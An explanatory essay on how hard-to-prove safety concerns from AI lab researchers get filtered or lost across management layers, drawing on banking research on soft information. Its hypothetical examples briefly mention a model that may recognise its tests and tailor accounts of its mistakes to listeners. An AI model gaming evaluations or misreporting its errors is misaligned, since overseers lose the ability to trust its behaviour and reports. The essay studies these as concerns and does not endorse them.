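# How tacit safety concerns get lost on the way up AI lab hierarchies

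## What is soft information, and when is a safety concern soft?

Economists use the term "soft information" for knowledge that is hard to put into numbers and that loses meaning away from the person who gathered it. People can record hard information, usually as numbers, and a stranger can interpret it the same way the collector did. The distinction comes from research on banks. A loan officer who has dealt with a shopkeeper for ten years knows things about her that head office doesn't, and economists wanted to know what happens to that knowledge when head office decides on a loan.

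AI companies divide the work in a similar way. Frontline researchers, the employees who train, test or monitor models directly, may watch one model for weeks. Executives and board members then decide what to do with it, relying mostly on what other people tell them. The researchers pass on some of what they learn as test results, but some of it stays a tacit concern, meaning a worry, based on experience or close observation, that its holder cannot fully state or prove. Economists have measured how layers of management weaken the use of soft information in bank lending. Those results bear only by analogy on whether the same thing happens to safety concerns in AI labs.

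### Telling hard from soft

*Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2018), a survey of the finance research, gives three tests for whether information is soft. The simplest is whether it is numerical. Financial statements, payment histories and stock returns are numbers, while opinions, rumours and managers' plans usually come as text. This test is weak on its own, because anybody can turn an opinion into a number. A bank could have its officers score every borrower's honesty from one to five, but the scores would still be soft unless one officer's 3 meant the same as another's.

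Liberti and Petersen also ask whether the meaning of a piece of information depends on context. Nearly everyone understands sales of $10 million in the same way, but the meaning of "the owner is trustworthy" depends on who is judging and what that person has seen. Liberti and Petersen connect this to the idea in contract theory that two people may both observe something that no outsider could verify. A loan officer can use records to show that a borrower paid on time, but has no document that would show the borrower to be honest.

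The remaining test is whether one person can collect the information and another can use it to make a decision. A phone app can gather the data for a mortgage application because somebody decided beforehand what to ask and how the answers would count. With soft information, the loan officer often doesn't know which details matter until a decision comes up and a half-remembered visit turns out to bear on it. It is hard to file a detail under the right heading before knowing what it will be used for. This seems especially relevant to AI safety, where nobody has yet written tests for some of the failures people most want to catch.

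A loan officer sends two files to an analyst in another city. The first contains a credit score, three years of accounts and a payment record. The analyst can read it in ten minutes and will probably reach the same decision as the officer. The second contains a mediocre credit score and a note from the officer saying that the owner is honest, that she told the bank about a lost customer before the accounts showed it, and that she will repay even in a bad year. The analyst can read the note, but lacks the ten years of dealings behind it and doesn't know how freely this officer praises borrowers. The analyst may therefore reasonably discount it.

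Imagine two reports inside an AI lab. The first shows that a model refused 62 percent of dangerous requests on a standard test, below the lab's written threshold of 90 percent. Anyone can see that the model failed. The second comes from a researcher who has spent a month reading the model's transcripts and thinks it behaves oddly. It gives in too quickly when users correct it, and its accounts of its own mistakes seem tailored to the listener, but it hasn't failed any test. An executive who gets this report can't easily tell whether the researcher has discovered a problem or is just having a bad week.

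These are differences of degree. Liberti and Petersen describe a continuum and compare it to the line between debt and equity, which is also blurry in places. The benchmark score is softer than it looks, since its meaning depends on how the testers worded the requests and how many attempts they allowed. The researcher could make her unease harder by counting how often the model gives way and comparing the figure with last year's model. Turning soft information into a score, test result, threshold or standard written record is called hardening, and some of the information is lost in the process.

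A form in the survey's appendix, which loan officers at an international bank fill in for each client, shows how far soft information can be hardened. The top grade for market position requires a share of over 50 percent, which is hard information. The grades for managers' "ability to act decisively" run from "Proven to be Very Strong" down to "Hopeless", and two neighbouring grades have the same wording, "Good, but Untested". An officer who chooses between those two must be relying on something that isn't on the form.

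Nineteenth-century American credit agencies ran into the same limit. They collected facts and gossip from local merchants, lawyers and bankers, reduced these to two scores, and sold the scores to distant merchants who had never met the borrower. For an extra fee, a subscriber could visit the agency's office and read the full report. The full reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did, according to research that Liberti and Petersen cite.

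Soft information can still be wrong. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, 2018) used the internal records of a large federal credit union and found that relying on soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends, and around national holidays. Officers who had previously worked in sales also did worse with it. A researcher's hunch shouldn't get extra weight for being a hunch, and a lab that acted on every hunch would make many mistakes.

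### Hayek and Polanyi

The idea is older than the banking research. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central economic planning on the ground that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Knowledge like this "cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those very differences. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who holds the information. Organisational economists call this delegation. He also recognised that the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the system and somehow has to learn enough to fit in with it.

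Hayek's idea links directly to banking. In *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms* (2015), Stein says that his notion of soft information follows Hayek's. He had earlier used a model in *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002) to explain why small firms might use such information better than large hierarchies.

The word "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a scientist who turned to philosophy. According to the LSE, he left the laboratory convinced that philosophers had described the formulas laboratories exchange but almost ignored the skills needed to work in one. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the observation that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still fail to recognise it at the bedside.

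Two of his examples are closer to the case of the researcher with the odd model. Psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The people soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised the man only after they played a film of him walking about.

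Polanyi thought people could make some of this knowledge explicit by attending to the details, as researchers do in motion studies of physical skills. He also warned that focusing on the parts can make people lose their grasp of the whole. For example, if someone says the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, it stops meaning anything to them.

Writers on soft information tend to cite Hayek and Polanyi together, but the two describe different obstacles. Hayek's shipper could explain about the empty hold if somebody telephoned, but nobody at the centre knows to ask, and the empty hold won't appear in the monthly figures. In Polanyi's case, Fuchs could not have given a description that identified his accomplice, however long he talked. Worries inside an AI lab can meet either obstacle, as well as a third that has little to do with knowledge.

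### Three kinds of concern

People sometimes have concerns they cannot put into words. For example, a researcher who has read thousands of transcripts may be bothered by something in the new ones but have no good answer when her manager asks what it is. She may be picking up a real pattern, through what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, or she may just be tired.

Other concerns are easy to state but hard to prove. An executive can immediately understand "I think the model has learned to recognise our tests" and still have no way to check it before the launch date. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asks in its company questionnaire whether a company's policy protects people who report in good faith, without requiring them to be certain of a violation. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) shows four answers, all of them yes. This protection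 is sensible, but it does little for someone who can't yet say what the report would be about.

Putting a number on a concern of this sort doesn't prove it. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance to AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. These estimates have the same weakness as the honesty scores. Two people who both answer 5 percent may have different things in mind, and no record exists that would settle who is right. Unproved concerns can also be loud. Fortune also reports that more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs took part in a July 2026 letter. If the message of such a letter gets lost, the reason won't be that nobody could articulate it.

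Staff also document some concerns that their superiors would rather not hear. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has compiled disclosures from across the industry. According to AIWI (2026), the safety team at Elon Musk's xAI raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company did not act on them. If that is right, the failure came after the information had reached the team's superiors.

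People probably confuse these because they can all produce the same complaint, that management didn't listen. A single worry can also change in kind over time. Our researcher might start with a vague unease, find words for it in March, run an experiment in April, and by May have a written result that threatens a product launch.

The bank research applies mainly to concerns that people cannot state or cannot prove, because its central problem is information that the sender can't credibly pass on. A head office that overrides a plainly bad credit score hasn't lost any soft information. Similarly, when an executive has understood a documented concern but doesn't welcome it, better communication won't help much, and evidence about power and incentives is more useful. The two problems overlap somewhat, since Liberti and Petersen also describe theories in which employees blur what they send upward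 when their interests differ from their superior's.

### From the researcher to the board

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. In a simplified AI lab, a frontline researcher reports to a team lead, who reports to a safety executive. The executive brings matters to an internal committee that reviews models before release, and the committee advises the chief executive, who answers to the board. Actual labs arrange their committees and reporting lines differently, and in some a concern can skip a step. Hierarchical distance is the number of management levels between the person who gathers information and the person who decides. In the simplified lab, there are four levels between the researcher and the board.

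Suppose the researcher with the odd transcripts escalates her worry. Her team lead can ask to see the transcripts and knows that she rarely complains. The safety executive oversees several teams and sees her worry as one line in a weekly summary. The committee works from a report that lists tests and thresholds, with no row for her worry. The board may hear that the model passed, perhaps with some reservations among staff. Filtering means dropping, shortening or softening information before passing it on, and everyone in this example could be doing it honestly. Liberti and Petersen point out that people higher up a large organisation have limited time and attention, so either someone has to condense the information that reaches them or people lower down have to make the decisions.

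That story is an inference from the theory. As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure how much soft information an AI lab loses between its researchers and its leadership.

The closest thing to a study that follows safety concerns up a lab's hierarchy is an anonymous survey by AIWI and Coventry University, open to staff at six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report. Even a good one would record only what employees believe happened to their concerns, which is valuable but doesn't show how much of a concern remained as it was passed upward.

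Other work examines policies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) draws on a company survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety documents that companies publish. It gives one company 25 percent for its speak-up culture, noting that the framework has a policy for raising concerns but doesn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. A company could score well on both even if none of its researchers' hunches reached its leaders.

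*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on lab workers' worries about the safety of their work. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought its members weren't "technical enough". This filtering happened between colleagues, before any manager was involved, though one engineer's complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

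Banks are easier to study than AI labs. A bank makes many loans, keeps a file on each, and decides some near the loan officer and others several levels up, so researchers can compare how much the officer's judgment counted. A similar study of a lab would need the lab researcher's original concern, the version each level received, and the final decision. No lab is known to have opened such records to outsiders, and concerns that were never written down may have left no records.

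## Why does a hierarchy lose soft information?

A researcher may notice something odd in an AI model's transcripts and decide that investigating it isn't worth a week of her time. She then never forms a concern that someone could filter or overrule, so the loss would stay hidden even if the lab opened all its records to outsiders. Stein's 2002 model of firms explains how an organisation can end up with many decisions like hers. Some soft information is lost on its way up the hierarchy, but on this account a good deal of it is never produced.

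Stein had banks in mind, and the economists who worked on related problems before him wrote about firms and government offices. Any conclusions about AI labs drawn from their theories are inferences.

### Research that nobody does

Stein imagines a firm with two divisions, each with a manager who oversees two possible projects. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm has four units of capital and can put zero, one or two into each project. Good projects return enough more than bad ones that taking a unit from a bad project to give a good one a second raises the firm's total return. The capital can stand for resources other than money, such as lab space, which Stein mentions, or computing time.

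The managers gather the information. A manager who works harder is more likely to learn which of his projects are good, but he dislikes the effort, so he works only as hard as the benefit to him justifies. He wants his division to produce as much as possible, so he always prefers more capital to less, though he tries to use whatever he has sensibly. If the chief executive asks about his projects, he will therefore say that both are good. When his information is soft, she learns nothing from his answer because she can't check it.

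Suppose first that each manager controls two units of capital, as if he ran his own small firm. Half the time, one of his two projects is good and the other is bad. Knowing which is which then helps him, because he can put both units into the good one. In Stein's illustrative numbers, a bad project returns 0.05 on one unit, while a good project returns 0.10 on one unit and 0.19 on two. Putting both units into the good project therefore returns 0.19, compared with 0.15 for splitting them. This gain of 0.04 arises half the time, so the manager's knowledge is worth 0.02 on average. Stein calls this average gain Δd.

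In a hierarchy, a chief executive sits above the two managers and can move capital between them. She has four projects to watch and learns less about each. With probability q, her own research tells her whether either division is a "star", meaning that both its projects are good. If only one division is a star, she gives it all four units. The other manager may have worked hard to find out which of his two projects was good, but he now has nothing to invest in it. Since the other division is a star one time in four, a manager's research is useless with probability q/4, and its value to him falls from Δd to Δd(1 − q/4). When q is 1, it falls from 0.02 to 0.015. The extra capital he sometimes receives doesn't make up for this, because with four units he can fully fund both projects and doesn't need to know which is better.

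He responds by doing less research. Whether the firm suffers depends on how much less. Stein's formulas, with his numbers and a chief executive who always spots the stars, give a total return of about 0.35 if the managers stay fully informed and about 0.32 if they stop doing research altogether. Two independent, fully informed managers would produce 0.34. Central control gains a little by moving capital to the better division and can lose more by discouraging the people who know the projects. This loss can occur even though the chief executive makes the best use of what she knows each time she moves capital.

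Extra layers of management further discourage people from gathering information. Stein considers a larger firm with four junior managers, two middle managers and a chief executive, and then removes the middle managers. The junior managers do more research, since fewer people can take their capital away. The chief executive also does more, because her rough knowledge of the divisions no longer competes with that of well-informed deputies. Stein adds that a firm can get stuck in a "control-freak" pattern, in which the chief executive intervenes often, the managers stop gathering information, and their ignorance gives her more reason to intervene.

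The result reverses when managers can sometimes document what they learn in a form the chief executive can check, such as the geological studies behind a proposal to drill for oil. Documented good news now wins a manager more capital, which he values far more than a slightly better use of the capital he already has. Stein shows that the value of research to the manager rises above Δd + z/4, where z is the chance that he can document what he finds. When z is close to 1, he gains at least 0.25 on top of the original 0.02. A manager without authority therefore works harder than one who has it, to win over his boss. In this version the hierarchy does better than the separate firms in every respect, though Stein cautions that his model leaves out other factors that might favour smaller firms.

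A manager whose documents show two bad projects keeps quiet. The chief executive can't take his silence as proof that the projects are bad, because he may have found no evidence either way. If managers discover and document the truth 80 percent of the time, silence raises the probability of two bad projects from 25 percent to about 63 percent.

A safety concern is usually bad news about somebody's project. A product team whose standing depends on launches is much like the manager with two bad projects, and has a reason to say nothing when a test clearly shows a flaw. A safety team that gains staff and computing time by documenting flaws has a reason to report it. Stein's model doesn't include a safety team, but by its logic a lab that rewards hard evidence should get more of it from safety teams, though perhaps not much more from product teams.

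In Stein's model, managers can also choose which kind of information to pursue. They may choose information they can document, even when this makes their research much less productive, because a good report wins their division capital at another's expense. The firm then gets many well-documented reports that contain little information. Similarly, a researcher at an AI lab might spend a month producing benchmark figures that her committee will accept, when she would have learned more by reading transcripts.

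### An invented example

The same reasoning applies to a single researcher who has noticed that an AI model explains its mistakes differently to different users. In this example, with made-up numbers, investigating would take time that the lab values at 2. There is a 20 percent chance that she would find a real flaw, and acting on a flaw is worth 20 in the same units. The example assumes that she cares about the outcome exactly as much as the lab does.

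| Her situation | Expected gain | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| She has authority to act on a flaw | 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 2 | Investigates |
| Her superior acts on 40 percent of unproved reports | 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 − 2 = −0.4 | Leaves it alone |
| She spends 1 more on evidence at the outset, and her superior acts on 90 percent of such reports | 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 0.6 | Investigates |

Without the extra evidence, she investigates only if she expects her superior to act more than half the time. He may have good reason to act less often than that, since he hears many worries and most probably come to nothing. But if she doesn't investigate, the lab loses an investigation worth 2 on average, and he can't notice the loss. He will see few unproved reports and may conclude that there was little to report.

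With evidence, the investigation is still worth doing, but its gain falls from 2 to 0.6. Producing the evidence uses up 1, and another 0.4 is lost because her superior still turns down one report in ten. She also has to commit to producing the evidence before she knows whether there is a flaw, because she must set up controls and decide what to log before she starts. This assumes that money and effort can produce the evidence. If she can't put her worry into words, the option in the last row may not exist.

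The example leaves out things that would make her less willing to investigate, such as a manager who resents the report. It also leaves out curiosity, which would make her more willing. Researchers often look into strange behaviour because it is interesting or might make a good paper, and some would do so even if nobody ever acted on the result. Loan officers probably don't study a shopkeeper's prospects out of curiosity, so the discouragement could be weaker in labs than in banks, but no one appears to have measured it.

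### Who really decides

The important factor in the example is how often the researcher expects somebody to act, which an organisation chart doesn't reliably show. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may follow the executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

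A superior who hasn't studied a question does best to accept her subordinate's proposal if their aims are reasonably close, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate then has real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, his reward for becoming informed is (1 − E)b, where b is the benefit he gets from his favourite project and E is the chance that his superior informs herself and picks her own favourite. He therefore has less reason to inform himself when she is more likely to do so.

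They draw the odd conclusion that a firm should always overload its managers a little, because a superior with too many subordinates can't interfere much with any of them. But they distinguish this from ordinary monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and closer checks make people behave better. Close supervision does harm when the subordinate is supposed to discover something new. Labs do both monitoring, such as checking whether staff followed a security rule, and discovery, such as looking for a failure that nobody has yet described.

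Overload may not help a worried researcher, however. An overloaded superior helps the subordinate whose proposal is being considered, and before a launch that is usually the team that wants to launch. A release committee with two days to read a thick file will tend to rely on the people who prepared it. The researcher is asking the committee to depart from their proposal because of something it can't check. Urgency makes her task harder, because Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with less time investigates less and is more likely to approve what subordinates propose. If they are right, a tight launch date moves real authority towards the launch team even though the reporting lines stay the same.

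A subordinate may also withhold a clue that would help his superior investigate. According to Aghion and Tirole, he does this when his own chance of becoming informed is greater than the share of his benefit he would keep if she made the choice. Suppose a team lead thinks he has a 70 percent chance of working out his preferred fix for a problem, but expects to keep only half the benefit if an executive takes over. He would keep the clue to himself. He would pass it on if he trusted her to choose something he would like almost as much.

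Stein borrowed from Aghion and Tirole's work, in which a lack of authority discourages subordinates in general, but in his model it discourages them only when their information is soft. He argues that his version better explains why large banks seem to have more trouble with small-business loans than with credit cards or mortgages. Later research has tested this pattern on individual loans.

It isn't clear that a firm can give the researcher authority, though that is the obvious remedy. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and any delegation is informal. Stein takes a similar view of capital, since a chief executive can hardly sign away the right to reallocate it. Delegation would then depend on her reputation for not interfering. If a lab promises its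 safety team the power to stop a launch, the promise's value depends on how likely the researchers think the lab is to keep it when an important launch is at stake. In the invented example, their estimate is the 40 or the 90 percent.

Some evidence from outside banking suggests that incentives affect what people in hierarchies know. In *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani compared public officials' beliefs with objective benchmark data and found that 49 percent of officials were off by at least half of the benchmark figure. Briefings reduced the errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, but their effect depended on the incentives in the officials' organisations. The study doesn't test what happens to soft information, because the officials were asked about facts that somebody could look up. It does make it more plausible that officials can go without information when they have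 little reason to get it.

### Why a report turns vague

Suppose the researcher has investigated and is ready to report. She can say anything without penalty, and the executive can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which introduced the standard model, shows that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reports only which of several ranges her information falls in. The further apart their interests are, the less the receiver learns.

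Suppose the severity of a problem is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The executive wants a response that matches the severity, so that a problem of 50 gets a response of 50. The researcher is more cautious and always wants a response 10 points higher. If the executive believed her figures, she would report 60 when the truth was 50. He would soon learn to subtract 10, she would then have a reason to add more, and he could no longer infer the severity from her figures.

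A rougher report can still be credible. With a 10-point gap, she can use at most two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and he responds with the midpoints, 15 and 65. For a problem of severity 20, she would like a response of 30. Exaggerating would get her 65, which is further from 30 than 15 is, so she tells the truth. If the gap were only 2 points, she could use five ranges, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If the gap is 25 points or more, her messages carry no information.

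In the five-message case, the ranges widen as the problems get worse, from 4 points for the mildest to 36 for the most serious. A researcher who is known to worry more than her boss can be quite precise about small problems, but her serious warnings all sound alike. The pattern reverses for someone who wants a weaker response than the executive does, such as a manager with a launch to protect, and the reassuring messages are then the vaguest.

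Nobody in the example needs bad motives. A 10-point difference could be an honest disagreement about how careful a lab should be. There is also always a worse outcome available, in which the executive ignores every report and the researcher therefore puts nothing useful in them. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender knows what she will find, both sides would prefer the outcome with the most ranges. This doesn't guarantee that they get there, and some weekly status reports in large organisations may be stuck at the other end. (A proof in the original article contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected. The theorem itself was right.)

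Cheap talk is an extreme case. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with theories of verifiable information, in which people can withhold what they know but can't lie about it. This is roughly Stein's distinction between soft and hard information. A real warning usually falls somewhere in between, because the researcher will report to the same executive next month, and it will count against her if her last three alarms came to nothing.

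### What goes missing at each handover

Soft information would be lost even if everybody wanted the same thing. A safety executive who turns six teams' reports into one page has to leave things out. Vayanos (2003), in *The decentralization of information processing in the presence of interactions*, models this loss in a hierarchy by assuming that useful information disappears whenever somebody combines it with other information. Asking for clarification could restore some of it, but as an essay at Econlib points out, asking is harder in a bureaucracy because the person with the question isn't talking directly to the expert.

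Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials inevitably distort the information they pass up or down the hierarchy, and that these distortions often accumulate with each level. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and reflects their own preconceptions. According to Econlib, Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the American foreign service, compared the process to the children's game "whispering down the lane" and held that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also with the complexity of the message.

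Oliver Williamson modelled the idea mathematically in 1967 to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He assumed that each level carries out only a fraction of what its superiors intend, so the losses compound as a firm adds levels. He also cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on copying. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's drawing, and ended up with a recognisable cat.

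Williamson's fractions measured control on the way down, but the same multiplication works for information on the way up. In the simplified lab described earlier, a concern goes through four handovers to get from the researcher to the chief executive. If each handover keeps 80 percent of the information, a made-up figure, then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, reaches the chief executive, and about 33 percent is left after a fifth handover to the board.

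The multiplication shows how small losses compound, but it can mislead in several ways. Probably the most serious is that it assumes every manager loses the same share. If three managers in a chain pass on everything and one passes on only 20 percent, the average is 80 percent, but only 20 percent of the concern reaches the top. A lab with this problem needs to deal with that one manager, because removing one of the others wouldn't help more of the concern get through.

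Soft information may also lose most of its content at the first handover, when the researcher writes down what she has seen. Her memo can then be emailed to the chief executive unchanged. If the memo held 41 percent of what she knew, the chief executive would receive as much as after four equal losses. But a flatter hierarchy would help only if it brought the chief executive close enough to talk to her.

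An executive may learn all she needs from a short summary if it keeps the one sentence that matters, but without that sentence the other 90 percent of the memo won't help her. It is therefore safer to read the 41 percent as the chance that the crucial sentence gets past all four managers, assuming that each independently has an 80 percent chance of keeping it. That estimate is wrong if the managers share a bias. If all four think that vague worries don't belong in a summary, the first will delete the sentence and the other three will never see it.

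Finally, the sum describes a single chain that nobody checks. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied to Williamson that loss of control limits a firm's size only under some kinds of supervision. If employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, the number of levels doesn't limit how large the firm can grow. Their argument concerned effort, but something similar might hold for reports. A team lead who knows that the chief executive sometimes reads the original transcripts without warning has a reason to summarise them fairly. Downs similarly thought that organisations need duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels, even if they look wasteful, because people at the top can't otherwise tell how much distortion they are getting. A second channel adds less if it tends to fail when the first one does.

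### Telling the losses apart

All of these losses look much alike from the top, where an executive sees only that few concerns reach her and that those which do are thin. Counting how often managers reject concerns won't settle the matter. Aghion and Tirole warn that people who expect their superiors to overrule them censor themselves, so a count of overruled proposals is too low unless researchers correct for it. A lab in which management rejected no concerns last year might have excellent managers or very discouraged staff. More specific observations would help to separate the explanations:

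- Nobody gathered the information. Researchers who gain the power to delay a launch would start looking into more oddities, even if nothing else about their work changed.
- The researcher couldn't express what she knew. Her own private predictions about which AI models will cause trouble would be better than those of a colleague who shares her aims and has read all her reports.
- Someone distorted the message to influence the decision. The same person would describe the same evidence differently in an anonymous forecast and in a report to an executive, and the difference would grow with the gap between their interests.
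- Managers filtered it. Successive drafts would lose details or become milder at particular handovers, even between people who agreed about how careful to be.

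## What have studies of bank lending found?

Bank records let researchers distinguish some of these losses. A loan file often holds both the borrower's accounts and the loan officer's opinion of the borrower, and the bank records who made the decision and whether the borrower repaid. Economists have used these records to estimate how much an officer's judgment counts when someone else decides, and sometimes whether the loans turned out worse. Their results mostly agree with Stein's prediction that hierarchies handle soft information badly, but the economists also found a good deal of local judgment that was careless, biased or corrupt.

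### The officer's grades and the borrower's accounts

*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) is the most direct test. It studied the credit files of all 424 corporate clients that a large multinational bank had in Argentina in 1998. Each client had annual sales above 50 million pesos (then worth $50 million). Loan officers visited the firms and interviewed their managers. They recorded each firm's size and seven financial ratios, and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 other points, such as how professional its managers were and whether it had better technology than its rivals.

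The bank combined the ratios and the size into an objective score and the 18 grades into a subjective score. Liberti and Mian chose the word "subjective" because strictly soft information can't be recorded. They could track only the part of an officer's judgment that he had recorded as grades. If the knowledge he couldn't grade is more likely to be lost on the way up the hierarchy than the grades are, the true loss is larger than they estimated.

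The bank had five levels of approval. The loan officer himself decided for 27 percent of firms and an officer one level up decided for another 37 percent. The rest went to Levels 3, 4 and 5. If senior officers trusted the grades as much as the loan officer did, good grades should have raised a firm's credit by the same proportion whoever decided. Liberti and Mian tested this with an equation that comes, in its simplest form, to:

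log(credit) = a + b·S + c·H + d·High + e·(S × High) + f·(H × High)

S is the subjective score and H the objective one. High is 1 if the decision fell to Level 3 or above and 0 otherwise. The effect of good grades on credit is therefore b at the lower levels and b + e at the higher ones. They estimated b at 0.41 and e at −0.43, which cancel almost exactly. For the objective score, c was −0.04 and f was 0.84. Converted from logarithms into percentages, the estimates look like this for a firm one standard deviation better than average on one score and average on the other:

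| Where the firm is better | Credit if Level 1 or 2 decides | Credit if Level 3, 4 or 5 decides |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's grades | 51% more | 2% less |
| The accounts and size | 4% less | 123% more |

The two small negative figures are effectively zero. A firm with ordinary accounts that impressed its loan officer could expect 50% more credit if that officer or his immediate superior made the decision, but no extra credit if someone higher up did.

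Oddly, the lower levels seem to ignore the accounts. Liberti and Mian suggest that an officer who knows that he or a close colleague will make the decision works everything relevant into his grades, including what the accounts show, so the accounts add nothing further. If they are right, officers wrote different files for near and distant readers, and part of the difference between levels arose when the officer filled in the form, before any superior had read it.

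Differences between the firms might explain these results. The bank tended to send up larger loan requests, firms in volatile industries and firms with poor credit histories, and a large firm's accounts may reveal more. Officers weren't passing up the cases they felt unsure about, though, because the bank's credit manual fixed the level of approval from 19 facts that the bank knew before the officer began his investigation, such as the size of the request, the collateral and the central bank's credit score. When Liberti and Mian applied the manual by hand, they got the right level for all 424 firms.

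The manual's rules also have sharp cut-offs. A firm that asks for slightly more than a cut-off may go to a distant officer while a nearly identical firm stays at the branch, and there is no reason for accounts to become suddenly more revealing at the same point. Liberti and Mian let the influence of both scores vary smoothly with each of the 19 facts and attributed only the remaining difference to the hierarchy. They also compared firms that had the same loan officer, in case the bank had given its best judges of character the firms they could approve themselves. In an earlier draft, Liberti and Mian (2006) also dropped the firms closest to the cut-offs, since those were the most likely to have adjusted their applications to get a particular decision-maker.

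With the controls for officers and rules, the weight on the grades still fell by 0.68 at the higher levels, and the weight on the accounts rose by 0.82. These estimates are less precise than the simple ones. For the grades, the data are compatible with anything from a slight drop to one nearly twice the estimate.

If information gets lost because it is hard to check, the grades that are hardest to check should lose the most weight. Anyone can partly check a loan officer's view of an industry's prospects against public figures, but not his view of whether a firm's managers act decisively. The weight on the harder-to-check grades fell by 0.52, and the weight on the others fell by 0.23. The difference is in the expected direction, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.2, so we can't be confident that the weight on the harder-to-check grades really fell further.

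### Distance and familiarity

Officers at Level 2 used the grades about as much as the loan officers did, but the grades' influence dropped at Level 3 and stayed low. This pattern doesn't fit the loss of a fixed share of the information at each level, which should have reduced the grades' influence a little at every step.

Liberti and Mian think the reason is where people worked. Level 2 officers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while Level 4 and 5 officers never did and were sometimes in another country. At Level 3, officers in the branch decided on 17 firms and officers elsewhere decided on 37. Those elsewhere relied more on the accounts and less on the grades. But with only 54 firms to compare, the difference for the accounts is barely distinguishable from chance, and the difference for the grades isn't distinguishable at all. In the rest of the bank, people higher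 in the hierarchy were also further away, so this study can't really separate the effect of rank from the effect of location.

Familiarity seemed to help too. When the loan officer had been at the bank for seven years or more, the grades lost much less of their influence at the higher levels. Senior officers may learn over the years how to read a colleague's grades. However, the result loses statistical significance if the dividing line is the median tenure, which was six years.

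Liberti and Mian favour the simple explanation that judgments are hard to communicate to people one doesn't work with. They think deliberate distortion is less likely, because an officer who distorted his grades to get his way should also have done it when the decision-maker sat down the corridor. But a boss that close may be harder to fool. Weak incentives are another possible explanation, because the officer knew before he started who would make the decision, and Liberti had found in earlier work that loan officers with more formal authority put more effort into gathering soft information.

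None of this shows that the bank lent badly. Firms approved at high and low levels did about equally well afterwards, both in defaults and in profits. But Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001, so the defaults are weak evidence about the quality of decisions made in 1998. The files also cover only firms that got credit, so they leave out any firm with excellent grades that a distant officer turned down.

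### What an extra layer costs

Other economists have looked for the effect of hierarchy by comparing whole banks. Berger, Miller and colleagues (2005), in *Does Function Follow Organizational Form?*, found that large American banks were less willing than small ones to lend to firms without formal financial records, which a bank can hardly judge without soft information. The large banks also lent at greater distances, dealt more impersonally with borrowers, had shorter and less exclusive relationships with them, and did less to relieve shortages of credit. These differences remained after allowing for how banks and borrowers choose each other. The pattern fits the theory of Stein, who was one of the team. But large banks differ from small ones in many ways besides their layers of management.

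In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) avoided this problem by studying a single bank in which the number of management layers changed at some branches. The bank was owned by the Indian state and had about 2,000 branches. If a branch's deposits and loans stayed above a fixed cut-off for two years, the bank added a layer by putting a more senior manager in charge. It removed a layer from branches whose business fell below the cut-off. About 500 branches gained or lost a layer between 1999 and early 2006.

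Skrastins and Vig focused on first-time individual borrowers who wanted less than 500,000 rupees, or about $11,000. A junior manager in any branch could approve a loan of that size both before and after the change, but afterwards he had another superior who could overrule him. The researchers compared each reorganised branch with its own past and with what happened over the same months in branches that were not reorganised.

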